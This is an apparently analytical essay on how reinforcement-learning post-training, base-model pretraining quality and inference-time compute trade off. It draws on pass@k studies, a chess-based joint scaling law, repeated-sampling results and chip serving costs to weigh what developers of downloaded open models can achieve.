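These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that it may learn less. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a proof works is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Rewarding partial success would provide more information, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that using a model to score intermediate steps requires extra inference.

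The argument also doesn't fully explain why RL's slope is lower. If RL were always 30,000 times less informative than pretraining, its curve would start further to the right on a logarithmic chart but could be just as steep. For the slope to be lower, learning has to become less efficient as training goes on, which longer rollouts could cause. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope, which is about the difference that Ord found between RL and inference. A developer could cap the length of rollouts, but in the ScaleRL experiments a tighter cap lowered the maximum performance that training could reach.

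Ord suspects that the main drawback of learning so little is narrowness. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose individually, whereas RL improves whatever the developer has built tasks for. Experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues partly support this. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its results on every other test. So using more RL compute in one field does not reliably make a model better overall.

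### When RL stops being cheap

Poor returns from RL mattered little while it was a tiny share of training compute. If RL uses a fraction r of the compute used for pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r). When r is 1%, the total grows by 9%. When r is 10%, it grows by a factor of 1.8, and when RL equals pretraining, by a factor of 5.5. As r increases further, the factor approaches ten. Ord estimated in November 2025 that leading companies had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million, which nobody can pay for. Further progress would then depend more on inference, whose cost recurs with every use. Ord argues that this shift also matters for governance.

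Money also limits pretraining. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding cannot keep compute growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. By his estimate, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. That makes RL's low slope less of a disadvantage relative to pretraining, because developers could not just go back to scaling pretraining.

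Another reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, relies on efficiency gains. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, the same budget buys ten times as much effective compute every 1.6 years. At this rate, a millionfold gain would still take nearly ten years. Ord later wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* that he expects an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later, rather than in 2026.

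Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025) noted that OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. It projected that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, above 10^26 FLOP, by about 2026. Growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

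The forecast used DeepSeek-R1 as a guide to where o1 had started, and put R1's RL at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of pretraining. DeepSeek's later disclosure shows that this was too high. All 147,000 chip-hours behind R1-Zero and R1 would come to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP even if the chips had always run at their full 16-bit speed. The earlier estimate for R1-Zero, based on the likely length of its rollouts, is about 40 to 75 times lower than Epoch's figure. At the assumed growth rate, starting that much lower would delay the meeting point by five to nine months. OpenAI has never said how much RL compute o1 used, so nobody outside the company can correct the forecast properly.

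Later evidence is mixed. In July 2025, only two months after the forecast, xAI showed a chart suggesting that RL for its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute as pretraining. A chart in a launch video is weak evidence, and in November Ord thought that RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 that December was over 10% of pretraining compute. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing firm's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, spent more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. If that is right, RL overtook pretraining for at least one model at around the predicted time. But overtaking the pretraining of a modest base model is much easier than reaching 10^26 FLOP, since DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, for example, took about a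 thirtieth of that.

A small developer that downloads its base model pays nothing for pretraining, so ten times more RL always means ten times more spending on training. A leading company whose RL is at 10% of pretraining can get the same increase by less than doubling its total spending. For the small developer, RL is cheap only in absolute terms. The earlier example of 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $1.7 million at 10% utilisation. Ten times as much compute, close to that of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, would cost $17 million, and another tenfold increase would cost $170 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $560 million. These figures exclude the cost of tasks and failed runs, and would be 2.5 to 5 times higher at the lower utilisation that R1-Zero seems to have had.

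Early spending on RL therefore buys the most improvement per dollar. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Some developers got strong results with even less. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10^20 FLOP for RL, although Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by an OpenAI model. Going from $17 million to $170 million is much harder to justify. By Ord's estimate, it helps about as much as letting the model think three times as long, and it helps less if the run is already near its ceiling.

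## How much the result depends on the base model

The highest ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments came from a larger base model, so a developer that downloads a base needs to know how far RL can take that model. More training can make up for a mediocre base if RL creates abilities, but if RL only makes existing abilities reliable, whoever pretrained the base has already determined most of what the finished model can do. Since 2025 researchers have tried to decide between these views, mostly by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after RL.

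### Measuring ability with pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds, usually averaged over all the problems in a benchmark. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In this formula, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-attempt selections that contain no success. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and gets 2 right. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Treating the observed 20% as the true success rate would give 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

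RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. For example, suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time before RL. If it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second after RL, its pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

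Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics problems, and ran similar tests on programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

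In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss of coverage was small at first. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three finished with coverage less than a point above the base model's 69.1%. Coverage fell further with longer training, possibly in part because of overfitting. At 128 problems per step, the model trained on each problem about 29 times in 450 steps. After step 150, its pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 also fell on the training problems.

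The RL-trained model rarely solved problems that the base model couldn't. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts in mathematics, so the team removed easily guessed AIME problems and read the reasoning on the six hardest ones left. On five of those, the base model reached the correct answer through valid reasoning at least once.

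Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's solutions. They checked only two problems, and found that the solutions resembled those the base model was already most likely to write. They conclude that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve.

Even if they are right about the bound, the trained model was still far below it. After 450 steps it solved 28% of new problems on the first attempt, while the base model solved 69% within 256 attempts. RL had closed less than a third of the gap between the base model's pass@1 and its pass@256. The run was also small, with about 460,000 rollouts compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million, and the team left open whether much longer training would surpass the base model.

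Pass@256 is also a poor measure of usefulness when nobody can pick out the right answer. A programmer with good tests can try 256 programs, but someone who wants legal advice can't do much with 256 conflicting opinions. On long tasks, better reliability can amount to a new ability. If a task has 50 independent steps, raising a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing the task from about 0.5% to 60%.

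### When RL teaches something new

Some experiments have produced models that solve problems the starting model could not solve in any realistic number of attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL, a 2025 experiment in prolonged RL, did this on puzzles that the base model handled badly. They note that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell what the model learned and why.

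Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. They invented a written programming language for it and generated new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in any pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary GRPO also failed, because every attempt got the same reward of zero.

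The team then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Training on partial credit alone stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. But when the team switched back to an all-or-nothing reward, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its score jumped to nearly 100%. At 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle, the flat stretch took about 350,000 rollouts. A developer watching the score would have had little reason to continue the run.

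RL may not have created this ability from scratch. Even 12,800 failures in a row across 100 test puzzles are consistent with an average success rate of around 0.02%, so the starting model may already have been able to solve them on rare occasions. For practical purposes, though, it could solve the puzzles only after RL. The method needs tasks on which a checker can award partial credit, and in easier settings Sun and colleagues found that RL mainly made the model better at what it could already do. The trained models coped with harder variants and with new combinations of familiar features, but did poorly when a problem called for a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

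The best-documented ability that RL adds to a base model is combining existing skills in new ways. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to predict what individual functions do to a string of text. After RL, it could also predict the result of applying one function after another, including pairs that were not in its training data and chains of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier pass@k studies found no new skills because they used tasks on which the base model already did well.

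For a model to learn to combine skills through RL, its training tasks have to require combining them. RL on single functions did not teach Yuan and colleagues' model to chain them. The models in *OMEGA* often got more than 69% on each of two mathematical skills after practising them separately, but usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, with much less benefit in the other direction.

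*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics by linking two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. On test questions that linked three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model got 69% right after this training, compared with 40% after RL on separate problems. A 14-billion-parameter model got 70% after RL on separate problems. On this test, linking the training problems raised the score about as much as using a base model more than three times the size.

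*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of models' solutions, which a pass@k score alone does not show. The models played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After RL, they solved longer puzzles and used arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. They learned to split a problem into two balanced parts before they learned long one-sided chains, and some of those chains stayed unreliable.

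RL can also fail to teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned separate calculations in modular arithmetic, but RL then brought no improvement on chains of three to five calculations unless the earlier fine-tuning had included a few chains of two. The paper calls this result "in tension" with the one from Yuan and colleagues. The difference may depend on whether the model ever succeeds by chance. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on combined tasks reached 40% to 48% by itself, and RL from that point reached 50% to 61% with half as many tokens as the direct run. A small set of worked examples can therefore help a developer avoid a large RL run that achieves little.

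The choice of RL method also affects coverage. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* starts from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that solved 16% of a set of hard olympiad problems within 32 attempts. Fine-tuning on puzzles added 7 percentage points and RL another 6, but RL also made the model less likely to try a hypothesis or backtrack. A bonus for unusual correct solutions restored this behaviour and added 7 more points, for a total of 36%. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be due to particular training recipes.

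### A joint law for pretraining and RL

These studies mostly compare a model before and after RL. Measuring how much a better base helps requires pretraining many bases and running the same RL on each, which would cost far too much with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran this experiment with chess. They built networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters like ordinary language models and pretrained them to predict the next token in records of human games. Each move took four tokens from a vocabulary of 81.

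The team then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with written-out reasoning, which consisted of several possible continuations of the game followed by the best one. In the RL stage, the models attempted other puzzles under GRPO and got a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. The team tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters at different points in their pretraining. One formula described the results:

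R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference of 10^20 FLOP. Logarithms are base 10. So f(L) is the score that a model with loss L reaches after 10^20 FLOP of RL, and g(N, T) is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in RL compute. The formula approximates the rising part of ScaleRL's S-curve with a straight line, so it sets no ceiling on the score as RL compute grows.

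Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if models with lower loss always scored higher, rose from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. With more RL, the models' ranking followed their pretraining more closely, so RL did not even out the differences between base models.

The fitted values of f show how much a small difference in loss matters:

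f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L)

A model with a loss of 0.50 scores about 24%, and one with a loss of 0.48 scores about 30%. Shen and colleagues also fitted f for other amounts of RL compute, and those fits imply that the weaker model gains about 4 points from each tenfold increase, so it would need around 40 times as much RL compute to match the stronger one. Lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 takes only about three times the pretraining compute, according to their version of the Chinchilla formula. A developer choosing between two open base models gets this advantage without any extra pretraining by picking the better one.

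The better base model also improves faster with RL. Pretraining on ten times as much text added nearly 2 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. The number of parameters had a weaker effect.

Some direct evidence suggests that the base model also sets a ceiling on what RL can achieve. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL runs were long enough for the team to fit the full S-curve. Across ten versions with different amounts of pretraining, the estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, with higher ceilings where pretraining loss was lower. On these estimates, the weakest version would never catch up with the strongest, however long its RL continued.

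A developer that pays for both pretraining and RL also has to decide how to divide its budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, starting RL early left the model too weak to benefit from it, while at larger budgets extra pretraining helped less and less. When the team also used the fitted law to choose the model size, the best RL share was about 20% at budgets where the 50-million-parameter model was optimal and 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was.

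Those shares apply to pass@1. RL raised pass@16 sharply for the smallest model at first, but for the larger ones it left pass@16 nearly flat and sometimes lowered it slightly. Additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL, as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest.

Because every chess position has a limited set of legal moves, the team could see where RL moved the probability. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it lifted some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened some of the model's favourite wrong moves, which helps to explain why pass@16 barely improved. Lifting unlikely correct moves looks like discovery, but it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because a move with a probability of 4% would turn up at least once in 100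 attempts about 98% of the time. A pass@k test with large k would therefore count it as something the model could already do.

### How far the chess results carry

Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for text by pretraining a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical. They saved 14 versions along the way, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those trained on more text improved faster. But all 14 came from one pretraining run, in which loss fell as the number of tokens grew, so the test can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of more tokens.

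The chess law becomes less accurate at larger sizes. When the team removed all the runs of one model size and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model. That last error is larger than the weaker model's gain from a tenfold increase in RL, even though the model was only 3.4 times larger than any in the fit. DeepSeek-V3 has 54 times as many active parameters as the largest of these models, and its pretraining took about 50,000 times as much compute as the largest chess run. The 28% share and the exchange rate of 40 to three are therefore too unreliable for planning a run of that size.

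Chess is also unusually well defined. A puzzle has one correct solution and requires no knowledge of the outside world. All the pretraining text was about chess, so a lower loss meant a better grasp of chess. A general language model's loss averages over recipes, news and computer code, and two models with the same average can differ widely in mathematics. The ordering of the models is more likely to carry over to language than the numbers are, because it held in both settings and has a plausible cause. A model with better pretraining succeeds more often at the start, which gives RL more to reinforce.

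### Differences between open base models

Developers can't choose a base model just by comparing published losses, because losses depend on the test text and on how each model splits text into tokens. They have to try RL on the candidates, and the same training can affect each one differently. For example, in an experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same problems improved on different tests.

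*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares Llama, Gemma and Qwen models before and after RL, with up to 16 attempts per question. After RL, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B stayed far ahead of their original versions at every number of attempts, and Qwen2.5-7B stayed clearly ahead. Qwen2.5-1.5B's lead shrank as attempts increased. The paper presents the wide leads as evidence of new reasoning ability, but 16 attempts are too few to show that, because both Llama and Qwen base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up in Yue and colleagues' tests.

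The difference between the two Qwen models suggests that size matters at least as much as family, so a fair comparison of families needs models of similar size. A large gain from RL can also be misleading, since a model that starts badly has more room to improve. A developer should choose a base model by its score after a trial run of RL and by how fast that score is still rising.

### What a developer gets with a downloaded base

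A developer that downloads a base model gets its starting success rate, its rate of improvement under RL and probably its ceiling, without paying for any of them. If a leading company keeps a better base private and runs equally good RL on it, the chess results suggest that it will stay ahead and that extra RL is an expensive way to catch up. This supports the ceiling claim to some extent, but it supports the entry claim less, because current RL is far from getting everything it could out of existing bases. A newcomer with good tasks can nearly match a company that trains a larger base on less suitable ones, as the comparison between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models shows for one kind of problem.

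RL can't easily supply material that pretraining left out. *The RL Training Recipe*, an article in the newsletter Machine Learning at Scale, describes an experiment that varied how often a certain type of context appeared in the pretraining data, while always using that context in half of the RL tasks. When the context made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to transfer the model's reasoning skills to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on the hardest tasks, with gains of up to 60% in pass@128. In this experiment, a small amount of basic material in pretraining determined whether a large amount of RL worked, though the threshold may well differ in other settings.

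RL is a particularly inefficient way to teach a model facts. Suppose a question has 1,000 answers that seem equally plausible to the model. It will need about 1,000 rollouts on average to hit the correct one, and until then RL has nothing to reinforce. A single sentence of pretraining text can state the answer. A developer can fill a known gap with continued pretraining on the right documents, or give the model a search tool. Either is practical for one language or one industry. Matching the breadth of a much larger pretraining run is harder, because the developer would first have to find thousands of such gaps.

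## What inference-time compute can and cannot replace

A developer whose base model is weaker than a rival's can try to make up the difference by using more compute when the model runs. The developer can spend a thousand times the usual compute on one hard problem and nothing extra on the rest. But this works much better on some tasks than on others, and the developer has to pay for the extra compute each time.

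### Three ways to spend it

The simplest way to use more inference-time compute is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do. A model usually has to learn this first. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that prompting alone did not get a model to improve its answers by revising them, so they fine-tuned it to do so.

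Another way to use inference-time compute is to make many attempts in parallel and have a selector choose one. The selector can be a program that runs tests, a second model that scores the attempts, or a majority vote. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with longer reasoning on mathematics problems, using a model with 32 billion parameters. For the same accuracy, longer reasoning took fewer tokens, but voting was up to 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran side by side.

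The last form is the agent, a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line and reacting to the results. A long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the agent also has to manage its context, the text it currently has in view. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, had the model replace its earlier steps with a summary whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. They also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and raised the token limit from the usual 64,000 to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from 1 million to 10 million on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

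The larger budgets raised scores substantially on both of those benchmarks, on TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) and on cybersecurity tasks. The effect was weaker elsewhere, and the best way to use the tokens varied. Running separate attempts in parallel helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, probably because each new attempt has to start from scratch. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues also told the model whether each submission was correct, which few real users can do. This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

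Newer models generally scored higher at large token budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A developer with an older or weaker model can improve its results by using more tokens, but if the leading company uses as many with a better model, the gap may well remain or grow.

### Many attempts need a good checker

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. On average, two of the 100 answers will be right. If the problem comes with a reliable test, the developer can run it on all 100 answers and keep those that pass. Without a test, the developer has little basis for choosing among them. A majority vote fails if any wrong answer appears more often than the right one.

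The test also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, about two wrong answers will pass along with the two right ones, and the developer will have to pick one of the four at random.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help with and without an automatic way to check the answers. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, had up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with tests. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On a sample of problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems within 100 attempts and to 98.4% within 10,000. But when an answer had to be chosen without the answer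 key, the best selection method, using votes or a scoring model, got only 40.5% right with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000.

Even with a good test, repeated attempts help less than the 2% example suggests, because problems differ in difficulty. If the DeepSeek model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault in SWE-bench Lite, five attempts would solve 58% of them. Five attempts actually solved 30%. The model quickly solved the problems that were easy for it, and many of the rest needed dozens of attempts or more.

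Repeated sampling can find a model's rare correct answers, but if pretraining has left them too rare, no practical number of attempts is enough. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, a family with up to 12 billion parameters, 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competitive programming tasks, and none solved any. They suspect that Pythia's pretraining data contained too little code. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the same tasks with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

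Automatic tests also have faults. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. In the competitive programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. A developer relying on such tests can discard good answers and, when sampling thousands of times, may select answers that pass the tests whether or not they are correct.

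When a good test exists, a weak model can be cheaper. With five attempts per fault, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per fault, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Those are 2024 models and prices. The comparison slightly favours the open model, because the closed models had only one attempt.

### A small model against a larger one

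Snell and colleagues tested whether inference compute could replace pretraining. They ran a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the MATH benchmark and divided the problems into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They gave the model extra inference compute, either to revise its answers or to search for a solution using a second model that scored each step. They compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, keeping total compute equal.

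The smaller model could match or beat the larger one on easy and medium problems, but extra inference compute helped very little on the hardest ones, where a larger model was the better use of compute. This fits the results on repeated sampling, since the hardest problems were by definition those the small model almost never solved.

There are reasons to be cautious about the figure of 14. The experiment covered one base model and one benchmark, and Snell and colleagues did not count the compute needed to sort the problems by difficulty. They also gave the larger model no extra inference compute. The experiment does show that how much pretraining compute can be replaced by inference compute depends on the task, so a single number can mislead.

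The trade-off also affects how a developer should pretrain. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter ignores what the model will cost to use. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for repeated sampling to the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here k is the number of attempts, and the last term is the penalty for making only a few. Training and inference have separate compute budgets, 6ND for training and 2Nk for inference, counting one token per attempt. With the inference budget fixed, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts.

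The best models under these budgets were much smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal size and trained on far more text. In one comparison, two models were each pretrained with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters and enough inference compute for about two attempts per question. The other had only 37 million parameters, so it could train on about 115 billion tokens (3,100 per parameter) and make 27 attempts per question. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the small model scored 49.9% and the larger one 27.3%. Fine-tuning reduced the advantage of long training somewhat but did not remove it.

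Those scores are pass@k, so they assume a perfect checker. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10^25 FLOP, about three times the compute behind DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but nobody has tested them near that scale. The small model also scored higher with the same amount of pretraining compute, spent on more data and fewer parameters. If a newcomer's tasks have good tests, downloading a small open model with long pretraining and sampling it many times may work better than using a larger one.

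### When a larger pretraining run is cheaper

A larger pretraining run is a single expense, so if it gives the same results with less inference, it pays for itself after this many uses:

n = extra training cost / (cost per use of the smaller model − cost per use of the larger one)

Snell and colleagues put the same idea in terms of tokens. Let M be the ratio of the two models' sizes, and R the number of tokens a model will generate over its life divided by the number it trained on. For equal total compute, the smaller model can multiply its inference by:

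M + 3(M − 1)/R

With M at 14, this comes to about 258 times the inference if R is 0.16, 63 times if R is 0.79, and 16 times if R is 22. For the same total compute, a small model can therefore use much more inference on each task when it is lightly used than when it is heavily used. Snell and colleagues found that under heavy use, putting the compute into pretraining worked better on harder problems.

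Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Ord, suggests as a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. The figure draws on earlier work that gave values between 0.5 and 1. By this rule, replacing 14 times the pretraining takes about 43 times the inference. The small model in the last paragraph has enough compute for that when R is 0.16 or 0.79, but not when it is 22. This roughly matches where Snell and colleagues found the balance between inference and pretraining changing.

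The rule also gives a rough break-even point for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Ten times the pretraining is worth about 27 times the inference. Suppose a company can either use the existing model with 270,000 tokens of reasoning per task or pretrain a better one that needs only 10,000. If it divides the extra pretraining evenly between parameters and data, the better model has about 3.2 times as many active parameters, so each token takes 3.2 times as much compute. The additional pretraining takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and saves about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP per task, so the total savings match the extra pretraining compute after about 1.7 billion tasks.

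The break-even point comes sooner in dollars than in compute, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text. If H800s cost $2 an hour and run at 35% utilisation in pretraining and 5% in generation, the additional pretraining costs about $48 million and saves about 20 cents per task. The company breaks even after 240 million tasks. A service that handles 10 million tasks a day would reach that number in under four weeks, while a research group that runs 10,000 tasks would save only $2,000.

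These numbers could easily be several times too high or too low, since the rule of thumb is crude and the saving depends on how long the tasks are. But the difference between the two users is larger than that possible error. A company with a mass market has a strong reason to keep pretraining larger models even where inference could produce the same answers, while someone who wants a few thousand difficult answers doesn't, provided that extra inference works on those problems.

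According to Forethought's essay, many methods of using inference-time compute reach plateaus that no amount of extra compute can pass, and raising a plateau takes research. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, but a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it.

### Weights do not come with chips

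A newcomer that downloads an open model still has to run it. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte of memory. Even with a mixture-of-experts model, the chips normally have to hold all the weights, because different tokens use different parts of the model. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128, enough to hold the model with 128 gigabytes to spare. Storing the weights at four bits each would halve the space they need, perhaps with some loss of quality.

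The spare memory holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token of a task. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token. Each task in progress needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the text, so an agent with a long history uses much more memory than a short chat.

Serving many users at once makes inference cheaper, but Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that it also slows the response each user gets. A newcomer that runs one agent on its own server pays for eight chips and leaves most of their capacity idle. It can avoid this by paying a hosting company that serves the same open model to many customers, but then it depends on that company.

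Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and services, published a hardware benchmark in 2026 that measures how many agents a system can serve at once while keeping each response fast enough. According to NVIDIA, the test replays recorded programming work with requests of 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, and the company's results are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300, which NVIDIA sells in systems of 72 chips, and 1.4 for the older H200.

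At those rates, an eight-chip H200 server supports about 11 agents. Running 10,000 at once would take about 7,100 H200s or three GB300 systems. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, one agent costs about $2 an hour, which almost anyone can afford. Running 10,000 all year would cost nearly $190 million.

The gap between the two chips is probably smaller than these results suggest. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself, whereas Nvidia's engineers could tune the newer system, and Artificial Analysis cautions that the H200 may have more room for improvement. Epoch AI's model of inference hardware puts the GB300 at only eight times the H200, though for a different workload. By either estimate, a developer with older chips can run far less inference with the same downloaded weights.

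More reasoning per task makes the shortage worse. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle 1% as many tasks. Forethought's essay concludes that heavy inference makes open weights less valuable to users and less dangerous if they spread, and that stolen weights lose value for the same reason. That holds for anyone who wants to run a model at the scale of a large company, but heavy inference gives much less protection against someone who needs only a few successful runs.

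### Falling prices and growing capacity

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, which weakens all of these limits over time. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI compares two models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

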